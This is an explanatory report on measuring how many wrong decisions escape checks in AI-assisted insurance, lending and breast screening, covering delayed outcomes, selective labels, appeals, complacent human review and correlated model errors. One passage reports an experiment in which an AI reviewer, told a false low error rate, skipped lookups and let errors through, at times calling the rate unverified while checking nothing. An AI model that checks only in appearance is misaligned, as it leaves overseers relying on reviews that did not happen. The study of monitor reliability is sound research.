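The insurer starts with the list of released decisions that it uses for audits. For each claim, it records the date of the decision, the versions of the AI and the checks, and any later event that suggests a mistake. It has to decide beforehand which events count and how long to wait for them. It groups the events by the month of the decision. If it replaced its AI on 1 October and grouped events by the month of the complaint, it would blame the new system for October complaints that were mostly about the old one.

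Suppose the insurer counts upheld complaints. If one wronged customer in ten complains, the 1,000 escapes in a month eventually lead to 100 upheld complaints. Say that it upholds 20 of them within one month of the decision, 50 within three months, 80 within six and all 100 within twelve. The true escape rate has not changed all year, but the records look like this:

| Age of the decisions | Upheld complaints so far | Share of the 87,400 released | Upheld within three months |
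|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100 | 0.11% | 50 |
| 6 months | 80 | 0.09% | 50 |
| 3 months | 50 | 0.06% | 50 |
| 1 month | 20 | 0.02% | not yet known |

Complaints seem to have fallen by four fifths. Even if the escape rate had doubled in the latest month, that month would show only 40 complaints, and the insurer would still think it was improving. Waiting a fixed three months, as in the last column, removes the false trend, but the insurer then learns nothing about the two most recent months.

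It could instead scale up the counts for recent months. If a fifth of the complaints that eventually succeed usually do so within the first month, 20 so far suggests 100 in the end. But a count of 20 is consistent with an underlying average from 12 to 31, so the projected total could be from about 60 to 155. The projection also assumes that the delays stay the same. A backlog in the complaints department would make the AI look better, because fewer complaints would have succeeded by the time of the count.

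Sometimes the definition of a bad outcome sets a minimum wait. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studies small loans that the lender Monedo made to customers in Spain. Monedo classed a loan as bad after at least three consecutive months of delinquency. No loan can meet that definition in its first three months, so a lender that counted earlier would find no bad loans.

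Some cases also drop out before the wait is over. A customer who moves to another insurer after a wrongful refusal may never complain. The insurer should record that outcome as unknown, because a missing complaint is weak evidence that the decision was right.

### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The best-measured case is probably MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, the AI decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and helped the readers detect cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. After 19 exclusions, the groups had 53,043 and 52,872 women, according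 to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

A normal result is a released decision here, and the escapes are *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last scheduled one. The researchers fixed a margin of 20% beforehand. They would accept AI-supported reading as no worse than double reading if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. (Such a "non-inferiority" margin is one way to set a tolerance.)

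| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Miss rate (one minus sensitivity) | 19.5% | 26.2% |
| False alarms among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so the AI was within the margin. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not prove that the AI reduces interval cancers. The data are consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The same result would have failed with a margin of 15%. The interval is wide because interval cancers are rare. The rates correspond to about 82 cases in one group and 93 in the other, among more than 100,000 women.

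The miss rate did fall by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.031). This rate is the number of interval cancers divided by all cancers, including those found at screening, so it falls if there are fewer interval cancers or if screening finds more cancers. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its miss rate would still have been about 21.6%, because its readers found more cancers at screening. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from those extra cancers.

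Those extra cancers are hard to interpret because readers with AI found about 75 more, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have surfaced later, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

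The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75, against 89 in the other group) and fewer at stage T2 or above (38 against 48), which generally means a tumour over 2 cm across. These differences are somewhat encouraging, but the comparisons were only descriptive.

The result appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined. An earlier interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found that the AI reduced the reading workload by 44% without lowering the detection rate. It could not show how many cancers the readers had missed, because counting those required the two-year wait. A clinic that installs a newer version of the AI has no comparable evidence about that version.

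### Bad outcomes that nobody could have prevented

Some tumours grow after the mammogram, so not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in 37 (31.1%). All 119 results count as escapes if the written standard is "no cancer within two years", but only those 37 do if it is "a careful radiologist would have seen nothing".

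The choice also affects what a margin permits. If the Swiss share held in Sweden, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the standard group were visible on the mammogram. An increase of just under 20% in all interval cancers would add about 18. If all of these were visible cancers that the readers missed, such misses would rise by more than 60% without breaching the margin.

Lending has the same problem in a milder form. A loan with a 5% chance of default may be a sound decision at the right interest rate, even though one in twenty such loans will default. A lender can also approve an application it should have rejected and still get its money back. To separate bad luck from bad decisions, reviewers can re-examine the cases that went wrong, using only the information available on the day of the decision. They should also review some cases that went well this way, or they will find only the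 errors that caused harm.

### Applicants whose outcome never happens

Suppose a lender's AI receives 10,000 applications, approves 6,000 and refuses 4,000. After a year, 300 of the borrowers have defaulted, so the default rate is 5%. But the lender can't observe how many of the 4,000 refused applicants would have repaid, and the number could be anything from none to all of them. If it counts each default and each wrongful refusal as an escape, its escape rate is between 3% and 43% of all 10,000 decisions.

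A decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, which statisticians call the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. The court learns whether a defendant would return or commit another crime only if the judge releases them before trial.

The problem also affects tests of a new system, because outcomes are known only for the past cases that the old system approved. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a credit model seemed to let through about 1.4% bad loans when tested on previously approved applicants, but it let through about 21% among all applicants.

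The lender Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, which provides rare evidence of what happens to people a lender would normally refuse. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved in the usual way. Kozodoi and colleagues say that Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the random group is typical, 73% to 84% of the refused applicants would have failed to repay, so most refusals were right, but roughly one in five refused applicants would have repaid.

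### Checking some decisions harder than others

In other cases people can find out whether a decision was right, but they check some decisions more often than others. Suppose the insurer's staff recheck all 12,600 stopped decisions, but only 20% of the large claims and 1% of the small ones among the released decisions.

| Group | Decisions | Rechecked | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the group |
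|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 12,600 | 12,600 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Released, large claims | 17,400 | 3,480 | 80 | 400 |
| Released, small claims | 70,000 | 700 | 6 | 600 |

The staff have found 3,086 wrong decisions, and the checks had released only 86 of them, so the miss rate appears to be 2.8% when it is actually 25%. This error is called *verification bias*. It is common in medicine, where doctors are more likely to order a biopsy after a positive test than after a negative one, so the test seems to miss very little.

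Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It takes the share of wrong decisions among the rechecked cases in each group and applies it to the whole group:

estimated escapes = Σ (decisions in group × found wrong / rechecked)

estimated miss rate = estimated escapes / (estimated escapes + wrong decisions stopped)

Summing over the groups of released decisions gives 80 × 5 + 6 × 100 = 1,000 escapes, so the miss rate is 1,000 / 4,000, or 25%. The escape rate is 2.1% among the rechecked claims but 1.14% overall.

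The arithmetic is the same as for a stratified audit, but the assumption is more demanding. In an audit, a random number generator chooses the files. Here the correction assumes that, within each group, the rechecked claims are like the others. Suppose the staff chose small claims that looked odd and therefore found 18 errors instead of 6. The estimate would rise to 2,200 escapes and a miss rate of 42%, and nothing in the table would reveal the problem. (Six errors are also very few. Even with random selection, they are consistent with about 220 to 1,300 escapes among the small claims.)

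Statisticians call outcomes *missing at random* if the recorded facts explain which cases were checked, apart from chance. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats selective labels as a problem of this kind. It combines weights, based on each case's chance of having a known outcome, with a model that predicts the missing outcomes. This "doubly robust" estimate is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right. Both the weights and the predictions can be wrong if a loan officer refuses people because of something in their manner that isn't in the file.

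### Learning about the refused applicants

The most reliable remedy is to approve a small random share of the cases the system would refuse. If the lender approves 200 of its 4,000 refused applicants at random and 50 repay, about 25% of the refusals were wrong, or about 1,000 people, with a 95% interval of roughly 770 to 1,260. The other 150 loans go bad, leaving those borrowers with a debt and a damaged credit record. Monedo's 1,967 random approvals produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have.

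The insurer has no good reason to release stopped decisions at random. If it released 1% of them, about 30 more customers a month would receive a wrong decision. It can learn the same thing from a reference review of a sample of stopped decisions, since the answer is already in the file. Random release is useful only when the answer depends on the future, and it is defensible only when a mistake does limited harm that somebody can put right.

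Medicine has cases far beyond that limit. When doctors expect no recovery for a patient in a coma after a cardiac arrest, they may withdraw life support, and nobody then learns whether the patient would have recovered. No hospital could decide by lottery which of these patients to keep on life support in order to test a prediction model. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) instead scores a model against the real outcome where it is certain and against experts' guesses where it isn't. Those guesses are better than nothing, but the experts may share the pessimism of the doctors who made the original decision.

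An organisation can also use differences between its reviewers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that someone refused by one decision-maker might have been approved by another. Suppose the lender randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each of two loan officers. The strict officer approves 500 applicants, of whom 20 default, and the lenient officer approves 700, of whom 42 default. The 200 extra approvals lead to 22 extra defaults, so about 11% of these borderline applicants default, and the strict officer refuses many people who would have repaid.

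The subtraction assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one approves, but one officer may be better at telling good applicants from bad. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which each judge decides 1,000 cases, with 600 negligent defendants and 400 careful ones. One judge finds 590 people liable, 20 of whom were careful. Another finds 510 liable, 180 of whom were careful. A researcher would be wrong to assume that the first judge found the same people liable as the second, plus 80 more. Comparing officers also reveals nothing about applicants whom every officer refuses.

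Lenders have traditionally guessed how the refused applicants would have behaved, a practice called *reject inference*. Kozodoi and colleagues tested nine ways of using such guesses or related corrections to train a credit model, and only four did better overall than ignoring the refused applicants. Treating them all as bad did worst, raising the average share of bad loans among the applicants a model would accept from 23.9% to 31.4%. The researchers' own method reduced it to 22.1%.

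They had more success in predicting how well a model would perform. Their method uses an earlier model's scores to assign each refused applicant a probability of default. It then draws random outcomes from these probabilities many times, scores the new model on approved and refused applicants together, and averages the results. On the Spanish data, its typical error in predicting the share of bad loans was 1.3 percentage points, against 3.6 when they ignored the refused applicants and 11.7 for a doubly robust method they had adapted to lending. The method depends on the earlier model being roughly right about the refused applicants, whose outcomes were never observed. Simulations suggest that using even quite poor scores is better than ignoring these applicants, but a lender can confirm this only by approving some applicants at random.

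If the loan officers used information that isn't in the records, the data may support only a range, not a single figure. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for comparing algorithms with human decision-makers. It gives a single figure only if the recorded facts are assumed to explain the selection and every kind of case is assumed to have some chance of a known outcome.

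### What appeals can show

A refused insurance claim leaves a record if the customer appeals. The best public figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers often require *prior authorization*, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. The figures cover all denials, whether or not the insurer used AI.

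KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that the insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. That means that for every 1,000 denials, the insurers overturned about 93 on appeal and upheld 22. No one appealed the other 885, so the 80.7% overturn rate doesn't measure how many of all denials were wrong.

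More recent figures have the same gap. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests in 2025 and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. These figures leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers, so the overturn rate has not necessarily fallen from 80.7%. The rules require insurers to report only percentages, so an insurer that reports overturning 0% does not have to disclose whether it received any appeals.

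The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) measured the error rate directly with a random audit. Inspectors sampled 250 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, and 247 were eligible for the audit. After billing experts and physicians reviewed the files, the inspectors estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% interval of 8.9% to 19.3%.

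Only 2.8% of the denials were both wrongful under the rules and reversed within three months. That left about four fifths of the wrongful denials in force, although the insurers had reversed every wrongful denial in the sample that was appealed. The inspectors did not count reversals that insurers made while preparing files for the audit, because the audit may have caused them.

| Measure for prior authorization denials | Result |
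|---|---|
| Appealed denials that insurers overturned, 2024 | 80.7% |
| All denials that insurers overturned on appeal, 2024 | about 9.3% |
| Denials of requests that met Medicare's rules, June 2019 | 13.3% |
| Denials of such requests that insurers reversed within three months, June 2019 | 2.8% |

A denial can be correct when it is made and still be overturned because, as KFF notes, the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of the time, so insurers overturned at least 6% of all denials, more than twice the 2.8% in the audit. The two figures cover different periods and insurers, and some appeals take longer than three months, but missing documents probably explain part of the gap.

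The reversal rate also depends on how willing an insurer is to overturn its own denials. In 2024 it ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. Medicare Advantage insurers must send the denials they uphold to an independent reviewer, which may encourage them to overturn weak denials before that review. KFF mentions this as a possible reason why they overturn a larger share of appealed denials than insurers in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, where the share was 47%. An insurer could lower its reversal rate by rejecting more appeals.

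Appeals are still useful as a warning. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that in June 2024 insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and providers appealed 18% of these denials and won 95% of the appeals. At least some of those patients had needed the care, and the inspectors were concerned about the 82% of denials that nobody appealed. For inpatient rehabilitation, ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* reports a reversal rate of 43%, ranging from 14% to 86% across insurers. This spread is a good reason to review case files, but it doesn't show which insurer makes the most mistakes.

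To work out an error rate from appeals, an organisation also has to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose people appeal 11.5% of an insurer's refusals, and reviewers find that 60% of those were wrong given what was in the original file. If they also find that 8% of the unappealed refusals were wrong, the error rate among all refusals is 0.115 × 60% + 0.885 × 8%, or about 14%. About half of the wrong refusals would be ones that nobody appealed.

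The audit's 13.3% estimate has weaknesses. If one physician found a treatment unnecessary, the inspectors accepted the denial, but they called a treatment necessary only if a panel of three physicians agreed. This procedure removes denials wrongly counted as escapes without recovering escapes that were missed, so it probably lowers the estimate. Many of the denials also relied on insurers' own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan, and the official guidance was too vague for the inspectors to determine whether insurers were allowed to use them.

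The inspectors also reviewed refusals to pay for treatment that patients had already received, and estimated that 18.1% were wrong. In one case, an insurer's software had picked the wrong tax number for a physiotherapy provider and refused a $108 claim. The insurer discovered the error only after the inspectors requested data for the audit, and then reported that the same error might have affected 163 other claims.

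## Why can escapes rise while the AI improves?

The number of escapes in a month is the product of three numbers:

escapes = decisions × AI error rate × miss rate of the checks

The insurer's AI makes 100,000 decisions, 4% of them are wrong, and the checks miss 25% of the errors, so 100,000 × 4% × 25% = 1,000 errors escape. Suppose the insurer installs a better AI that makes half as many errors. If the checks still catch 75% of them, escapes fall to 500. But if the handlers come to trust the new system and the catch rate drops to 40%, there are 100,000 × 2% × 60% = 1,200 escapes, more than before. The break-even catch rate is 50%, because the miss rate has then doubled from 25% to 50%, which cancels out the halving of errors.

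Higher volume can also outweigh the improvement. An insurer with a better AI will probably give it more decisions to make. If the volume triples while the error rate halves, escapes rise by half even though the checks still catch the same share of errors.

| | Decisions | AI error rate | Catch rate | Errors caught | Escapes | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI | 100,000 | 4% | 75% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1.14% |
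| Better AI, same checks | 100,000 | 2% | 75% | 1,500 | 500 | 0.56% |
| Better AI, weaker checks | 100,000 | 2% | 40% | 800 | 1,200 | 1.34% |
| Better AI, same checks, triple volume | 300,000 | 2% | 75% | 4,500 | 1,500 | 0.56% |
| Better AI, weaker checks, triple volume | 300,000 | 2% | 40% | 2,400 | 3,600 | 1.34% |

(The escape rates assume that the checks still stop 10% of right decisions.)

With weaker checks and the same volume, the insurer catches 800 errors a month instead of 3,000. It sees the caught errors every day but the escaped ones only after an audit, so it may well conclude that the new AI is almost four times as good. With the same checks and triple the volume, the escape rate halves, but 500 more customers a month receive a wrong decision.

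*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) makes a similar argument about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, which can't control how much AI-written work people send them. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, where cutting the prevalence of targets from 50% to 1% raised the share missed from 7% to 30%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices.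 The usual explanation is that people who expect few targets demand more evidence before reporting one. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to wandering attention.

The effect can be large. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. They received no feedback during the main part of the experiment, but they knew the percentage in advance, so expecting few cancerous cells seems to be enough to make people miss more of them.

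Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on an app where people label medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images throughout. Some people also got feedback on practice images, half of which showed cancerous cells, and they missed fewer of the cancerous cells. An insurer that plants known errors in its handlers' queue might therefore raise their catch rate as well as measure it.

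None of these tasks involved checking an AI's work, and spotting a cell is very different from reading a claim file. The experiments give good reason to expect the catch rate to fall as errors become rarer, but the insurer can't use them to predict how far it will fall.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people checking an AI's work directly. They gave 36 people six Python programming tasks each, to complete with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the automatic checks covered only basic functions.

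Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although they presumably spent some of the extra time fixing the defect. Experienced programmers did better, but people who often used AI agents did not.

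In two other tasks, the defect made the automatic checks fail, so participants could hardly miss it. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after such a failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Vigilance may therefore fade quickly, but eleven tasks by six people are weak evidence. Overall, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

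Seeing their own mistakes may have helped participants more. The catch rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their results. Practice could also explain the rise.

The coding agent was wrong in four of the six tasks, so people had little reason to trust it. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, one regular AI user described how they respond to a more reliable system: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

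Dratsch and colleagues built up that trust on purpose in an experiment that Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions came from the researchers, not a working product, so the percentages may not apply in a real clinic.

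People can also keep overrating a system as it gets worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a study of 48 physicians, the diagnostic AI became less reliable during the experiment. Only 12.5% of the physicians reported noticing this, though 37.5% did when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

### The cost of checking

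Staff may also have too little time to check each decision. If the insurer's volume triples and the checks work as before, they will stop 33,900 decisions a month instead of 12,600, and the same staff will have about 37% as long for each one. Naito cites research on patent examiners who had fewer hours per application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

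Each hour of checking also finds fewer errors as the AI improves, so checking becomes harder to reward. At an error rate of 4%, a handler who catches 75% of the errors raises the accuracy of the output by 3 percentage points. At 0.4%, the same work raises it by only 0.3 points, so an accuracy bonus has to pay ten times as much per point to reward the work equally. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking at all grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

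It can even be sensible to check less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who decides how long to check each AI draft. If a draft has an error, the worker finds it after an average of *κ* minutes and spends *R* minutes repairing it. An error that escapes costs *c* minutes later. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above

q† = κ / (c − R)

With *κ* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, this threshold is 0.85%. If 10% of drafts have errors, the best choice is to check each one for about 12 minutes, which catches 92% of the errors. If 2% have errors, the best choice is about 4 minutes, which catches 58%. In both cases, 0.85% of the drafts go out with an error. In this model, a better AI saves time but doesn't reduce escapes until its error rate falls below the threshold, when the worker stops checking.

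That result holds only if the worker knows the AI's true error rate. If the worker underestimates it by a factor of two but still checks, twice as many errors escape. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the worker believes it has fallen to 2.5%. The share of drafts that go out with an error then doubles, from 0.85% to 1.7%.

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings and could look up one figure at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and each escaped error as a loss of 10 hours. Checking all nine figures would therefore take 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the briefs contained an error.

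Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate in 120 reviews. In 96% of them, the reviewer looked up either all nine figures or none. When the error rate was 2%, it looked up none in three quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it looked up all nine in 54% of the reviews, and at 10% or higher it always looked up all nine.

Lijo also gave the reviewer 40 briefs, 30% of which contained an error. When the instructions gave the true rate, no errors escaped. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups on average and let errors through in 22.5% of the briefs. Adding a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified but checked nothing.

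The 22.5% means that the reviewer missed nine of the twelve errors. If the true error rate had been 3% and the reviewer had missed the same share of errors, about 2% of the briefs would have gone out with an error. When the true error rate was 10%, no briefs went out with an error. So for this reviewer, reducing the AI's error rate from 10% to 3% would probably increase the number of escapes.

As Lijo acknowledges, the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. The reviewer was a single model following costs written into its instructions, whereas a claims handler isn't given such costs and gets tired or bored. The experiment also can't show whether the reviewer overlooks rare errors, because the briefs at 2% contained no errors and those at 5% contained only one. It is more relevant to an insurer that uses a second model as a check, because updating the error rate in that model's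 instructions may make it go from checking everything to checking nothing.

### Checks that miss the same errors

The insurer might respond to a falling catch rate by adding another check. If the two checks' misses were independent and each missed 25% of errors, together they would miss 25% × 25%, or 6.25%. That would reduce the original 1,000 escapes to 250.

But suppose that 20% of the errors are invisible to both checks, perhaps because neither has the latest wording of the storm clause. Each check then misses all of those and a sixteenth of the rest, still 25% in total. Together they miss 20.3%, so about 810 errors escape instead of 250. The second check costs as much as the first but stops only 19% of the errors that reach it.

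Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two checkers with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂:

share that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0.75 in the insurer's example.

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of results (33% by chance) and 42% on another (13% by chance). More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. So as the insurer's AI and its second model both improve, they may share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

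More recent studies have found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. By the same design-effect formula that applies to clumped errors in an audit, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. (A "wrong" answer here is one that differs from the majority of 100 people, and some of the items were ambiguous.)

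*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%). That rate is about 2.5 times what the correlations between pairs of models would predict. An insurer that measures only how often two models fail together may therefore underestimate how often a larger panel fails. A few of the 17 might be mistakes in the answer key, which would also make every model appear to fail.

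Buying the second model from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar (8.9% and 9.8%). With a second way of reading the activations, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Individual pairs accepted between 0.5% and 29% of false claims, so the insurer should choose a second model mainly for its accuracy.

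People also miss the same cases. In the blood-cell experiment, a majority vote of seven students missed more of the rare cancerous cells than a single student did. Each student was more likely than not to miss a given cancerous cell, so most of the group usually missed it.

To find out what another check would add, the insurer should test it on errors that audits have found in released claims, since those errors got past the existing checks.

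### When a better AI still reduces harm

At a constant volume, a good enough AI reduces harm overall even if people check it less, because there can't be more escapes than errors. If the insurer's AI is wrong less than 1% of the time, there will be fewer than the original 1,000 escapes even with no checks. If it is wrong between 1% and 4% of the time, the result depends on how far the catch rate falls. If the volume triples, the AI has to be wrong less than 0.33% of the time to guarantee fewer than 1,000 escapes without checks.

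The extra volume may also replace worse decisions. If staff used to decide the additional 200,000 claims, their mistakes on those claims disappear while the AI's escapes rise from 1,000 to 1,500. Customers then receive fewer wrong decisions overall if the staff were wrong more than 0.25% of the time, which seems likely. If the 200,000 claims are new, there were no staff mistakes to offset the 500 extra escapes.

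People's beliefs about the AI's ability also matter. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited time among projects done with an AI. A better AI always improves the joint result if the worker judges its ability accurately, but can make the result worse over some range if the worker overrates it. This finding is theoretical, but it agrees with Lijo's model.

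Experiments suggest that people make better decisions with AI help than without it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of court cases sometimes followed wrong advice, but they gained more from the correct advice than they lost. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Its help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where it was right and made no clear difference where it was wrong. These experiments don't show what happens when people who already use an AI get a better one.

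More escapes can also be reasonable if they come with enough of a reduction in checking. Using the figures in Lijo's instructions, the AI reviewer spent 27 minutes per brief at an error rate of 10% and let no errors through. At 3%, it would spend about 6 minutes on lookups, and the escaped errors would add the equivalent of about 13 minutes, for a total of 19. But this total combines checking time and the harm from escapes regardless of who bears them. The insurer saves its handlers' time, while a customer whose valid claim it refuses may bear most of the harm.

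## How is a tolerance chosen and declared?

The insurer can judge an escape rate of 1.14% only after it has decided how many escapes are too many. It should decide this before the audit, because anyone who already knows the rate will be tempted to set the limit just above it.

### What a declaration contains

A promise of "under 1.5% errors" commits the insurer to very little. A usable declaration also fixes how it counts, for example:

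| Item | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One claim that the AI settles, by payment or refusal |
| Denominator | All decisions released, including those a handler approved |
| Error standard | The current written standard and reviewers' instructions; disputed decisions count as wrong |
| Period | Each calendar month |
| Limit | 1.5%, with no accepted rate for the gravest errors |
| Confidence | 1,000 random reviews, with the numbers of escapes that mean "pass" and "breach" fixed in advance |
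| Subgroups | Separate samples and limits for storm, flood and theft claims |
| Response to a breach | Handlers check every low-confidence claim until an audit passes; the head of claims is responsible |

If an entry is missing, the insurer can meet the limit without making fewer mistakes. Without a minimum number of reviews, it could review 50 claims, find no escapes and report 0%, although the true rate could be as high as 5.8%. If it could choose the period afterwards, it could hide a month at 3% between two months at 0.7%, because the average for the quarter would be just under 1.5%.

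Testing separate limits for subgroups takes more reviews. If 2% of released claims concern floods, a random audit of 1,000 released claims contains only about 20 of them, too few to test any sensible limit. More limits also mean more false alarms. If the insurer tests ten types of claim, and each test has a 5% chance of failing a type that is within its limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one will fail even if all ten are within their limits.

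### Weighing the cost of review against the cost of an escape

One way to choose the limit is to compare costs. Suppose one more check by a handler costs $6 and an escape costs $600. If the handler catches every error, the check saves money when more than 6/600, or 1%, of the decisions are wrong.

The insurer's average rate of 1.14% is above 1%, so checking everything seems worthwhile. It would cost $524,400 a month and prevent $600,000 of losses. But the average combines two very different groups:

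| Released claims | Escape rate | Cost of checking them all | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,400 with low confidence | 10% | $44,400 | $444,000 |
| 80,000 with high confidence | 0.325% | $480,000 | $156,000 |

Checking the low-confidence claims saves about $400,000, and checking the others wastes most of that. If the insurer checks only the low-confidence group, 260 escapes remain, or 0.30% of what it releases. So the cost argument supports an overall limit of about 0.3%, and the 1% figure is only for deciding which groups are worth checking.

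This method depends on figures that the insurer can't measure well. If handlers catch only 40% of the errors, the break-even rate rises from 1% to 2.5%. The $600 is also an average over minor errors, such as misspelt addresses, and serious ones that leave families without a roof. The insurer has to guess what a wrongful refusal costs the customer, and arguably some errors shouldn't be given a price at all.

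### Comparing with the people who did the work before

The insurer could instead require the AI to be no worse than the handlers it replaced. If an old audit shows that handlers settled 1.5% of all claims wrongly, the limit in the declaration is 1.5%. This limit is easy to explain to customers, and the insurer can set it without putting a price on an error. The 20% margin in the MASAI breast-screening trial is a limit of the same kind.

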